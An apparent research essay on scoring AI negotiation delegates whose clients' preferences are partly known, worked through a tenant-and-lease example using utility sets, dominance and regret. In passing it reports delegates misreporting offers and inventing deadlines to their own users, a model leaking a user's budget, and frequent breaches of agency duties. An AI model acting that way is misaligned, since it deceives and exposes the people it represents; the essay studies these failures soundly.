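# Scoring AI Delegates When the Principal's Preferences Are Only Partly Known

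## The problem of grading a negotiator whose client has said little

An AI delegate is an AI agent that a person has authorised to negotiate and conclude a deal for her. She is the principal, or client, and the party on the other side is the counterparty. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe two separate channels. In one, the principal briefs the agent and gets the results back. In the other, the agent talks to a counterparty who probes and presses for concessions, and whose interests may conflict with the principal's.

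According to Liu (2026) in *Faithful Delegates?*, a user who sends such an agent to dispute a medical bill or sell a bicycle hands over authority to bind her, private information, and a stake in the outcome. In December 2025, agents running on the model Claude traded real belongings for 69 employees of Claude's developer, Anthropic, and closed 186 deals without going back to anyone for approval (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Afterwards a principal will want to know whether the delegate served her well. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a paper on negotiation between AI agents, treats faithful representation as a central question of trust in personal delegates.

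Counting closed deals is a poor way to grade a delegate. Liu tested 17 language models as delegates and found that 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one of the duties that agency law places on a human agent, such as keeping the principal's limit secret or staying within the authority she gave. Liu checks these duties against a log of the negotiation. But a delegate can keep every secret, obey every instruction and still sign at the worst price its principal would tolerate. So the grader also has to judge how good the deal was for the principal, compared with the others she could have had.

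Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of test negotiations over meeting times and purchases, includes such a grade, called outcome optimality. Among the deals that both sides could plausibly accept, the best one for the principal scores 1 and the best one for the counterparty scores 0. Microsoft's researchers warn that this grade mixes skill with luck, since a lazy delegate may face a counterparty who happens to open with a good offer. They therefore add a second score for the process, which measures how often the delegate did what a competent advocate would have done, such as opening with a position favourable to the principal and conceding only after exhausting the better options. That is a sensible addition, but the grader still needs to know what the principal wants to judge which positions are favourable to her and which options are better.

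When price is the only term, the grader needs to know very little. A buyer prefers to pay less, so the grader can rank any two prices, and her limit is the price above which she would rather walk away. The difficulty starts when a deal has several terms and the delegate can trade some of one for more of another.

### Issues, scores and weights

Researchers in automated negotiation call each term of a deal an issue, which *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) defines as a sub-problem on which the parties must find agreement. A deal settles all the issues at once. When a tenant rents a flat, the issues might be the rent, the break clause (how easily she can leave early) and the repairs the landlord promises to make. The number of possible deals grows quickly as issues and options are added. Ten rents, five kinds of break clause and four lists of repairs make 200 different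 leases, which is more than anyone will rank by hand.

The usual shortcut is to value the issues separately and add up. Each issue gets a score between 0 and 1. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fixes the ends of the scale by giving the best possible value of an issue 1 and the worst 0. Suppose the rents under discussion run from \$1,500 to \$2,000 a month and every dollar counts the same to the tenant. Then a rent of \$1,550 scores 0.9 and a rent of \$1,700 scores 0.6. Each issue also gets a weight, and the value of a deal is the weighted sum of its scores. For three issues and a deal $x$ with scores $s_1(x)$, $s_2(x)$ and $s_3(x)$, the additive utility is

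$$u(x) = w_1 s_1(x) + w_2 s_2(x) + w_3 s_3(x), \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1,$$

with no weight below zero. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, give the same formula for any number of issues and describe it as a commonly used model.

The weight on rent measures how much value a tenant gains when the rent moves from the worst figure on the scale to the best, with everything else held fixed, not how much she cares about rent in general. If the rents under discussion ran only from \$1,500 to \$1,520, even a tenant short of money would give rent a small weight, because she would gain almost nothing from getting the best figure.

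Adding up the values of separate issues also rules out some preferences. A tenant who wants thorough repairs only if she will stay for years does not fit the formula, because how much she values one issue depends on the outcome of another. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020), which uses the same model, acknowledges in a footnote that humans do not necessarily use an explicit utility function. The function is best understood as the grader's way of recording the trade-offs a person would accept, and it can be useful for that even if nobody has such a formula in her head.

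Grading a deal also requires other deals to compare it with. These should be the attainable deals, the ones the other side would have accepted, because it would be unfair to mark a delegate down for missing a lease that the landlord would never have signed. Microsoft uses a slightly different set, the deals that both parties could plausibly accept (negotiation theorists call it the zone of possible agreement). When the principal has said little, it's safer to define the set by the counterparty's willingness alone, because the grader doesn't know which deals the principal would accept. In a test, the grader knows the set from having written the counterparty's limits, but after a real negotiation someone has to estimate it.

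If the principal could have walked away, the list should also include no deal. Its value to her is her reservation value, which Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues define as the utility she receives if the talks end without agreement. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a paper on training small language models to negotiate, gives a buyer's delegate zero both when it reaches no agreement and when it pays more than the buyer's limit. Walking away and overpaying therefore get the same score, though any buyer would prefer to walk away. Liu's test avoids this problem by including scenarios, 10% of the total, in which no acceptable agreement exists and a faithful delegate has to leave.

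### A tenant, a landlord and five leases

Suppose a tenant sends a delegate to bargain with a landlord over the three issues above. The landlord would have signed any of five leases, A to E. The tenant's present lease is about to run out and she has no other flat in view, so the talks must end in a deal, and the five leases are the only attainable deals. Their scores are as follows, and higher is always better for her.

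| Deal | Rent | Flexibility | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Lease A is cheap but hard for the tenant to leave, while B costs more and lets her leave easily. C is middling on everything. The example assumes the issue scores are known, which makes the grader's job easier, and leaves only the weights uncertain. The tenant has said only that rent matters to her at least as much as flexibility, and flexibility at least as much as repairs, so $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3$.

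One sentence may look like an unrealistically thin briefing. I don't think it is far off.

The Claude agents that traded for Anthropic's staff worked from interviews of less than ten minutes, and one of them bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. People also find their own trade-offs hard to state. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, call utility functions "unwieldy, complex, and difficult for users to articulate". Asking more questions can tire the client, which Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, describe as elicitation fatigue. Long interviews also take effort, and saving effort is much of the reason for having a delegate. The economists Shahidi and Rusak expect demand for AI agents to depend on how users trade the quality of decisions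 against the effort they save.

Researchers have long worried about the gap between what clients say and what a negotiator needs to know. In *When will negotiation agents be able to represent us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) included accurate representation among the three themes they thought would move autonomous negotiation forward. A delegate facing this gap has to guess or ask, and whoever grades it later lacks some of the preferences needed to score its work.

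### How the choice of weights decides the winner

Suppose three delegates negotiate for the tenant in separate trials and come back with leases A, B and C. A grader who wants a single number for each has to fill in the weights. Here are the values of all five leases under three ways of doing so.

| Deal | All weight on rent (1, 0, 0) | Equal weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Rent and flexibility only (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
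|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90** | 0.467 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.567 | **0.65** |
| C | 0.60 | **0.600** | 0.60 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.50 |

All three weightings fit what the tenant said, because "at least as much" allows for ties. With all the weight on rent, A is the best lease, at 0.90 against 0.60 for C and 0.50 for B. With equal weights, C is best, B is second at 0.567, and A falls to 0.467, level with D. With the weight split between rent and flexibility, B is best. Each of the three delegates is therefore the best of the three under some weighting that the tenant's statement permits, so the grader's choice of weighting determines which one wins.

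The damage is larger if the grader reports the share of the available value that each delegate captured, where the worst of the five leases for the tenant scores 0 and the best scores 1. For the same behavior, the delegate that signed C then gets 0.40 from the first grader, which looks like a failure to push, and 1.00 from the second, while the delegate that signed A drops from 1.00 to 0.33.

The ranking of A and C also reverses under less extreme weightings, which matters because no real tenant cares only about rent. With a weight of 0.5 on rent and 0.25 on each of the other two issues, C is worth 0.600 and A 0.575, so C wins. With 0.6 on rent and 0.2 on each of the others, A rises to 0.640 and wins, while C stays at 0.600, as it would under any weights, because its three scores are the same. The switch happens at a rent weight of about 0.54. Probably few tenants could say whether their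 own weight is above or below that, and this one hasn't said.

On the scale of rents above, A saves her \$150 a month compared with C, but she gives up 0.4 on flexibility and 0.3 on repairs. The grader can't tell from her statement whether that is a good trade, because she said that rent matters most but not how much more it matters.

A grader could fill in the missing weights from another source, such as a survey of tenants, and get a decent estimate of what tenants on average would think of each lease. But the delegate was working for one particular tenant, whose preferences may differ greatly from the average for good reason, for instance if she moves often for her job. Running more trials doesn't correct this error. A grader who applies the same mistaken weights to a thousand leases will keep favoring the same kind of delegate, and the large sample will make the result look more reliable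 than it is.

The grade matters more when developers use it to train delegates as well as test them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* does this for meeting scheduling. The reward is the value of the agreed slot to the principal, scaled between the best feasible slot for the counterparty and the best for her. The delegate receives its principal's value function, so the reward matches her preferences by construction. If a developer had to guess the function, training would push the delegate towards that guess. If the guess put heavy weight on rent, the delegate would learn to negotiate leases like A, even for clients who would prefer C.

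### Grading without settling on one weighting

The alternative is to keep every utility function that fits what the principal has said, the admissible utilities, and to grade the deal against all of them. *Preference Programming*, by Salo and Hämäläinen, reviews methods built on this idea, which give useful recommendations without exact weights. Wang and Boutilier set out three families of method for software that must choose on a user's behalf, and a grader can apply the same calculations to a choice a delegate has already made. The first family looks for dominance: one deal beats another if it is at least as good under every admissible utility and better under at least one. For example, B scores higher than D on all three issues, so no choice of weights can put D ahead. This family requires only the set of admissible utilities, but it leaves some pairs of deals unranked, including A and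 C. The second family grades a deal by its largest possible regret under any admissible utility, where regret is the value of the best attainable deal minus the value of the one obtained. This requires a list of the attainable deals and a common scale, so that a loss of 0.1 counts the same under every utility. The third family averages over the admissible utilities. It ranks every pair of deals, apart from exact ties, but it requires a common scale and also a probability for each admissible utility, which the tenant has not supplied either.

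## What current tests of AI delegates assume about the people they serve

A grader can weigh a deal against every admissible utility only by knowing what the principal said. Most test designers avoid this requirement by inventing a principal with an exact utility function or a lowest acceptable price. They give those numbers to the delegate and use them to grade the deal. This makes scoring clear, but the delegate no longer has to work with partly known preferences, as a delegate for the tenant would. Anthropic's two trading experiments are exceptions because both involved real people with their own preferences.

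### Real people and short interviews

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. Each employee's Claude agent then haggled with the other agents on an open trading floor. Anthropic wanted everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy over the summer. The French technology site Clubic reports 201 participants.

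Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how much the agent had understood about their preferences. On average, the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but the agent still got almost two in five comparisons wrong.

Suppose an agent swaps one book for another that it ranks higher. If the books being traded are about as hard to compare as the ten in the test, the reader will be happier after 61 of 100 such swaps and less happy after the other 39. The real balance may be better, because an agent probably makes fewer mistakes about books it ranks far apart. Even so, a delegate that understands its principals only this well could trade very skilfully and still make many of them worse off.

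It therefore matters whose ranking Anthropic used to score the trades. According to Clubic, Anthropic used the ranking that Claude drew up, not the participant's own. In its summary, Anthropic mentions the participants' rankings only as a way to score how well each agent represented its person. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic used the participants' rankings to measure how well the agents understood them and Claude's rankings to measure how well the agents traded. Clubic is a second-hand source, so its account of how the trades were scored is less certain than the 61%.

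If Clubic is right, the score for trading measures how well each agent pursued its own guess at its principal's preferences. Suppose the tenant's delegate is graded that way. After a short chat, it concludes that she gives rent a weight of 0.6 and the other two issues 0.2 each, and it signs lease A. It gets full marks because A is the best of the five leases by those weights. But if she weights the three issues equally, A gives her only a third of the available value. The score separates skill at bargaining from skill at understanding the client, and a developer may want to know about each, but it doesn't show whether the delegate served the tenant well.

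The effects of model and instructions in Project Swap should be read with the same caution. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model made more difference to an agent's results. Clubic reports that agents running on Opus, the stronger model, scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku, the weaker one. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone leave with a book. Clubic puts the ruthless agents only 0.02 points ahead of the cooperative ones, which accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. If these points come from Claude's ranking, the 0.12 measures how much better the Opus agents did at getting the books they were after, and some of that gain must have come from books that the person wouldn't have chosen.

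Anthropic also concluded that the market fell short more because the agents lacked information about their participants than because of how they traded. A delegate still makes choices when it lacks this information. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, a test by one of the publication's writers, Claude Opus 5 was given only the words "coffee beans" and picked a medium roast 48 times out of 50, while two other Claude models favored a dark roast. A grader who relies on the delegate's own ranking may reward it for satisfying the model's preferences instead of the principal's.

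### When the prices and the principal disagree

In Project Deal, the earlier experiment with 69 employees, Anthropic asked the principals to judge the results. It ran the same market four times in parallel. Everyone had an Opus 4.5 agent in two runs, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time.

The people with Opus did better on price. When Opus sold an item in one mixed run and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got \$3.64 more on average. The median price in the market was \$12. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for \$65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for \$38. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

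After the trading, Anthropic showed participants the bundles of items they had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the bundles. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run. A fair coin tossed 28 times gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the rankings are weak evidence that people preferred what Opus, the stronger model, got them. Fairness ratings for individual deals were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the middle.

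Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with weaker agents may not notice that they are losing out. That is plausible, since few people would spot a difference of three or four dollars on an item that sold only once in the run they were looking at. But some of the 11 may have cared about something other than price, and reasonably preferred the run in which they paid a little more and got what they really wanted. The rankings can't separate these two explanations. A grader who counted only dollars would mark all 11 as mistaken, even any who had good reason for their choice.

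Participants' instructions about negotiating style had little effect here too. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got roughly \$6 more for each item sold, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they gave in their interviews, which averaged about \$26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. An asking price gives the delegate some information about what the principal wants, whereas "negotiate hard" is mostly an instruction about how to behave. This was a small pilot with volunteers from one company, but it gives some reason to cover preferences before tactics in a short briefing.

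### Invented principals with exact answers

A designer who invents the principal can test things that Anthropic's volunteers could not, such as whether a delegate obeys a limit under pressure. Liu wrote 252 situations for the test described earlier and put each under seven tactics by the counterparty, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The delegate's instructions contain one amount that it may accept on its own and another that it must never go below. Liu then measures the quality of an agreement as

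$$\text{surplus} = \frac{v-r}{v^*-r},$$

where $v$ is the value of the agreement, $r$ is the principal's limit and $v^*$ is the best value a faithful delegate could have reached. If the owner of a bicycle won't go below \$300 and a faithful delegate could have got \$400, a sale at \$350 scores 0.5.

This formula needs no weights because it covers only one issue, money. Liu's checks for breaches of duty don't need weights either, because a delegate that reveals its principal's limit has broken a confidence whatever trade-offs she would accept. The 48% figure therefore doesn't depend on a guess about those trade-offs. Across the language models tested, all openly available, the share of scenarios that ended correctly and without a serious breach ranged from 6% to 75%.

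The exact limit has a large effect on the surplus. Liu wrote a careful delegate as a set of fixed rules, and it captured 0.70 of the surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's limit, the figure fell to zero, because the program playing the counterparty responds by offering exactly the limit and refusing to move. Liu acknowledges that this program is harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

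Outside the test, people bargain over more than money. A patient disputing a medical bill might accept \$50 less to keep her diagnosis private. Liu handles such matters with rules. In 47% of the situations, the delegate may not mention a particular sensitive fact, and 28% include documents that it may share only with permission. These rules are sensible and make breaches easy to detect, but they also turn a possible trade-off into a prohibition, so nobody has to find out how much the patient values her privacy.

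*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the trade-off between making progress towards the principal's goal and protecting their private information. It introduces a collection of 10,298 cases for testing and training delegates. In the bargaining cases, a language model judge scores each reply 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for progress, and estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much private information the other side could recover from it. In training, the reward is the progress score minus half the leakage score. A delegate therefore earns more by scoring 0.67 for progress and leaking nothing (0.67) than by making full progress and leaking everything (0.5).

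The penalty of one half sets the weight on secrecy, and Huang and colleagues use it for every principal. They had good reason to include some penalty, since GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation, and a landlord would want that information. But how much progress is worth giving up to prevent a leak depends on the person and the secret. Huang and colleagues report progress and leakage separately when testing the trained models, so a reader who cares more about one can look at that result.

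They also test whether delegates resist manipulation. In these cases, the delegate reads material that may include fake endorsements or invented urgency, then picks one option from a list. Each case includes the principal's constraints and preferences. The delegate's choice is correct only if it matches the decision the researchers fixed beforehand from the honest evidence alone. Training raised the share of correct decisions by up to 29 percentage points.

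An answer key like this works well when the constraints determine the answer. If a client needs her savings within a year, a fund that locks them up for five is the wrong choice. But the tenant's statement leaves A, B and C all reasonable, and a designer would have to mark one correct and the other two wrong. If the key listed A, a delegate that resisted every trick and chose C would fail. The score is therefore best taken as a measure of resistance to manipulation in cases where the evidence and the client's statements leave one reasonable answer.

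### Hiding the preferences from the delegate

A designer can grade a delegate with an exact utility function and still require the delegate to discover it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, a study of how a user's presence changes a delegate's behavior. They adapted seven games, three of them from PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's loyalty test. As Liu describes it, PrincipalBench gives the delegate private limits and has another language model apply social pressure as the counterparty. The three games concern the sale of a bicycle, the sale of a used car, and an engineer's contract with an hourly rate and a duration.

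Pan and colleagues ran two versions of each game, for a total of 11,200 runs with eight models. In one, there was no user, and the delegate received the exact preferences in its instructions. In the other, the delegate had to ask a simulated user about the preferences. The simulated user was a language model that had been given the preferences and had to approve the final deal. They graded both versions with the same utility function.

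Payouts rose by 13.7% on average when delegates had to ask for information that they could have been given without asking, although one would expect them to do worse. About half of the gain (7.0%) remained when the user participated fully only in the opening consultation, and none remained when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The delegates also bargained harder on average when they had an active user, and the largest gains came in two games that were only about how to divide money.

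In the two games that most resemble the lease, by contrast, having a user present made no statistically significant difference to payouts. They rose 1.0% in a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood, and fell 0.7% in one where two players divide books, hats and balls. In both games, each side values the items differently, so a delegate does well by giving up what its principal cares little about.

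This could mean that the delegates learned everything important by asking, or that they missed part of what the user wanted and her presence made up for the loss in some other way. The payouts alone don't show which. To find out, one could ask the delegate to rank a sample of possible divisions before the bargaining starts and compare its ranking with the user's, which is essentially what Anthropic did with the ten books.

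The simulated user also has an exact value for every item and can always answer, whereas the tenant may not know how much rent she would pay for an easier break clause. The delegate misbehaved towards its own user in 14.3% of games, for instance by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. This is dishonest, and it also makes the user's answers less reliable as evidence of her preferences. If a delegate tells the tenant that the landlord is about to walk away, and she then says that A is fine, her answer is very weak evidence of how she compares A with C.

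The idea of hiding preferences from a delegate predates language-model delegates. In 2019, one league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly tournament for negotiation programs, gave each program a ranking of some of the possible deals instead of its utility function. The organisers then scored the outcome with the full function. In 2020 the programs could also ask for further comparisons, but doing so lowered their score. Competitors therefore had to decide how much to learn about the preferences as well as how to bargain. The organisers still had an exact utility function that determined the answer to every question.

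Human agents also misread their principals. Tomasz Wachowicz, Gregory Kersten and Ewa Roszkowska studied people who negotiated for a fictional principal through Inspire, an online system for teaching and research. Each participant received a description of the principal's priorities and turned it into a scoring system. Many of the scoring systems didn't match the description, and some even put the priorities in the wrong order. So even if a human representative's ranking replaced the AI delegate's, someone would still need to check it against the principal.

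### What a grader would have to record

To grade a deal against all admissible utilities, a grader needs the principal's statements, the attainable deals, and some of the principal's choices to set aside as a check. The five sets of experiments above supply these to different degrees.

| Experiments | Principal's statements | Attainable deals | Choices for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Swap | Five-minute chat | Partly visible from dozens of reruns | Ranking of ten books |
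| Anthropic, Project Deal | Interview of under ten minutes | Partly visible from four parallel runs | Ranking of four bundles |
| Liu | Exact limits and bans | Computable from the counterparty's program | None, the principal is a program |
| Huang and colleagues | Written goals, constraints and preferences | Listed only in the manipulation cases | None, the answer is preset |
| Pan and colleagues | Exact preferences or a simulated user's answers | Uncertain, since a language model decides what to accept | None, the user follows an exact function |

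The principal's statements are the easiest to collect, because the briefing usually happens in writing. The grader should keep the principal's own words as well as the delegate's summary, since the summary may already contain the delegate's guesses. The grader also needs to know when the principal said something and what the delegate had told her before. The timing matters in Liu's test because in 30% of the situations the principal tightens her limit partway through, and a deal that meets only the old limit counts as a breach.

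Clubic, citing the *Financial Times* and an unnamed source close to Anthropic, reports that the company has considered a more formal record, a document signed by users that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment. Such a document would help settle whether a delegate had exceeded its authority. It would help less with the choice between A and C unless it included questions about trade-offs, and most people would probably leave much of such a long form blank.

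Attainable deals are harder to identify because they depend partly on what the delegate does. In Liu's test, the counterparty becomes willing to pay more when the delegate shows a relevant receipt or escalates the complaint. A grader who counted only the offers available to a passive delegate would not penalize a delegate for failing to take these steps. Liu avoids this by comparing each agreement with the best value a faithful delegate could have reached. When the counterparty is a language model, the grader could instead rerun the negotiation many times from the same starting point and collect the deals the model accepts. This would miss some attainable deals, but it is better than treating the signed deal as the only one possible.

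The table's last column has the fewest entries, and tests with invented principals can't fill it. Real people's choices let the grader check whether her set of utilities describes the person at all. Suppose that after the negotiation the tenant says she prefers lease D to lease B. No weights can explain that answer, because B dominates D, so the grader has probably got the issue scores wrong or left out something the tenant cares about. A choice between A and C would help to show which of two delegates had served the tenant better. The grader has to withhold some of these answers when she builds the set, because a set fitted to an answer will always be consistent with it.

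## Turning a principal's statements into a set of utility functions

To build the set of admissible utilities, a grader writes each of the tenant's statements as an inequality. Before the tenant says anything, the set contains every combination of three nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each statement then removes the combinations that would make it false.

### From sentences to inequalities

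The tenant has made only the first statement in this table. Each of the other three rows shows what would happen if she added only that statement to the first.

| Statement | Inequality | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "Rent matters at least as much as flexibility, and flexibility at least as much as repairs." | $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3$ | Five-sixths of all weightings |
| "Rent matters at most twice as much as flexibility." | $w_1 \le 2w_2$ | Half of the remaining weightings |
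| "I would rather have C than A." | $0.4w_2 + 0.3w_3 \ge 0.3w_1$ | 59% of the remaining weightings |
| "I can't pay more than \$1,700." | rent $\le$ \$1,700 | Leases B and D, but no weightings |

The shares are areas on a drawing of all possible weightings. They aren't probabilities, because nobody has said that the tenant's weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in the drawing.

A principal's order of importance may not match the order of her weights. If she says that rent matters most, she may just mean that she worries about money, which isn't what a weight measures. The grader can instead ask whether she would rather have the rent cut from \$2,000 to \$1,500 or the worst break clause replaced by the best. If she picks the rent, then $w_1 \ge w_2$.

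A bound on a trade-off adds some information about how much more rent matters. Few people could say that rent matters exactly 1.6 times as much as flexibility, but many could say that it matters more, and at most twice as much. *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2001) bases its method on imprecise ratios of this kind. A question about money can produce the same bound. If the tenant would pay \$250 more a month, half of the rent scale, to get the best break clause instead of the worst, then $w_2 \ge 0.5w_1$, which is the second row of the table rearranged.

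She can also compare two whole leases without ever hearing about weights. Subtracting the scores of A from those of C gives

$$u(C) - u(A) = -0.3w_1 + 0.4w_2 + 0.3w_3,$$

and if she prefers C, this difference can't be negative.

A limit works differently because it rules out deals without changing the weights. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) keeps hard constraints separate from the utility function for this reason. A lease at \$1,750 breaks a limit of \$1,700 however good its break clause is. The grader should check that the tenant means the limit strictly, though, because plenty of people who give \$1,700 as their maximum would pay \$1,750 for the right flat. If the tenant is one of them and the grader treats the limit as absolute, a delegate that signs B will fail, even though B is the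 best lease for someone who cares equally about rent and flexibility and not at all about repairs.

### Why checking the corners is enough

The weightings consistent with the tenant's one actual statement form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first section used these three corners to show how the winner changes.

Every other weighting in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. For example, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) is the average of the first and last corners. One deal's lead over another is a weighted sum, so the lead at any weighting is the same average of the leads at the corners. C's lead over A is −0.3, 0.05 and 0.133 at the three corners, so at (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) it is −0.083, halfway between −0.3 and 0.133. An average always lies between the lowest and highest values averaged, so calculating the lead at the three corners is enough to establish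 that C is never ahead of A by more than 0.133 or behind by more than 0.3 at any of the infinitely many weightings in the triangle.

The shortcut works for any question that is linear in the weights, which includes every comparison between two deals with known scores. It doesn't settle whether some weighting makes a deal the best of five, because a deal can be best in the middle of the triangle without being best at any corner. A grader can answer that question with a linear program, a standard calculation that maximizes a weighted sum subject to a list of inequalities.

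If the principal ranks all the issues by importance, there are as many corners as issues. The first corner puts all the weight on the top issue, the second splits it equally between the top two, the third splits it equally among the top three, and so on. *Extreme point-based multi-attribute decision analysis with incomplete information* (Ahn, 2015) gives a simple way to find the corners for several widely used kinds of statement, but not for every kind. Other statements can produce far more corners. If a principal with ten issues says only that none deserves more than 0.2 of the weight, there are 252 corners, and with twenty issues and a cap of 0.1 there are 184,756. Linear programs are useful here too, because they don't require a list of the corners.

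Some statements leave a set of weightings that is not convex, meaning that the average of two weightings in the set can fall outside it. Suppose the tenant had said only that repairs are not her top concern. The weightings (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) both fit, but their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), puts repairs on top. Punkka and Salo (2013), in *Preference Programming with incomplete ordinal information*, study incomplete rankings like this one and suggest that they can help groups who find it hard to agree on numbers, such as two people renting a flat together. The calculation is harder, because it becomes a mixed integer program, which also has to choose between separate cases. With three issues, the grader can do this by hand, checking first the weightings that put rent above repairs and then those that put flexibility above repairs.

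### When the scores are uncertain too

The lease example takes the issue scores as given, so every dollar of rent counts the same. Real tenants may value a saving that brings the rent within their monthly budget much more than an equal saving when the rent is already within it.

The UTA family of methods, which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos introduced in 1982, drops this assumption. The grader assumes only that a better option on an issue is worth at least as much as a worse one, and leaves the sizes of the steps open. She also merges the weight and the score into one unknown number for each option, because multiplying two unknowns would make the inequalities nonlinear. The same linear programs still work, with more unknowns.

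The drawback is that fewer comparisons have a definite answer. With the original scores, C is ahead of D at all three corners, by 0.2, 0.05 and 0.133, so C beats D under every weighting consistent with the tenant's statement. Suppose that D's break clause lets her leave with three months' notice, C's requires four, and her employer gives staff three months' notice of a move. Nearly all the value of flexibility might then lie in the step from four months to three. If C's clause scores 0.2 for her and D's scores 0.9, then at the weighting (1/2, 1/2, 0) with the rent scores unchanged, D is worth 0.65 and C 0.40. B still beats D however the steps are scored, because B is better on every issue.

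Further questions can narrow the range of possible scores. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses questions about gambles. If the tenant would take a rent of \$1,700 for certain over a coin toss between \$1,500 and \$2,000, then \$1,700 scores at least 0.5. The grader may also assume, even if the tenant hasn't said so, that each additional dollar saved is worth no more than the one before, which adds another set of linear inequalities. That assumption is reasonable for many people, but it would be wrong for a tenant whose budget makes one particular cut in rent especially valuable.

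### Issues that affect each other

Even with free scores, the formula still adds up separate issues. It can't describe the tenant from the first section who wants thorough repairs only if she will stay for years. Generalised additive utility can, because it values small groups of issues together and adds up the groups. For this tenant, one function could cover rent and another could cover each combination of break clause and repairs:

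$$u(x) = f_1(\text{rent}) + f_2(\text{flexibility}, \text{repairs}).$$

An issue can also belong to more than one group. A single group containing every issue can represent any preferences, but then the model needs a separate value for every deal.

The ten rents, five break clauses and four lists of repairs in the first section combine into 200 possible leases. After the grader fixes the utility of the best lease at 1 and the worst at 0, the utilities of the other 198 are still free to vary.

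| What the grader assumes | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Additive, scores known | 2 |
| Additive, scores unknown | 15 |
| Flexibility and repairs valued together | 27 |
| No structure at all | 198 |

The saving is far greater for larger problems. Braziunas and Boutilier describe a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Their model puts the attributes into 13 groups of at most five and needs 378 parameters. Finding the choice with the smallest maximum regret took about a second, so computing time isn't much of an obstacle even at that size.

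The form of the tenant's answers also affects how hard the computation is. Braziunas and Boutilier treat each group's weight and the values inside it as separate unknowns, which the model multiplies together. If each answer concerns only one group, they can work out the groups separately and keep the problem linear. An answer that involves several groups, such as a choice between two whole leases, can make the problem quadratic and harder to solve.

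Asking about only one group at a time can give misleading answers. Suppose flexibility appears in one group with rent and in another with repairs. The grader could add 0.2 to every entry with an easy break clause in the first group and subtract 0.2 from the matching entries in the second. Every lease would keep the same value, but the order of the combinations within each group could change. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in an earlier version of the paper, warn that such questions can seriously misrepresent a person's preferences unless the groups are calibrated against each other. They propose holding the connected issues fixed during a question ("suppose the rent is \$1,700") and also asking a few questions about whole deals.

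### The theorem behind judging by agreement

A theorem in economics gives graders a further reason, beyond lacking the right utility function, to count one deal as better than another only when every admissible utility function ranks it higher.

In the standard theory, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person ranks lotteries, meaning outcomes with known probabilities. If her ranking satisfies certain axioms, a single utility function represents it, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether this idealisation is appropriate (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

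Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops this axiom. Aumann (1964), in a note with the same title, corrected one of its theorems, which was false as first stated but holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences. The tenant's preferences meet this condition because the three corners define them.

Economists now call a single function an Aumann utility if it respects every strict preference a person has. The weighting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) respects every strict preference that follows from the tenant's statement. But it also ranks C above A, by 0.60 to 0.57, and she has never expressed a view on that pair. Any single function has this problem, because it ranks every pair of deals whether or not the person does.

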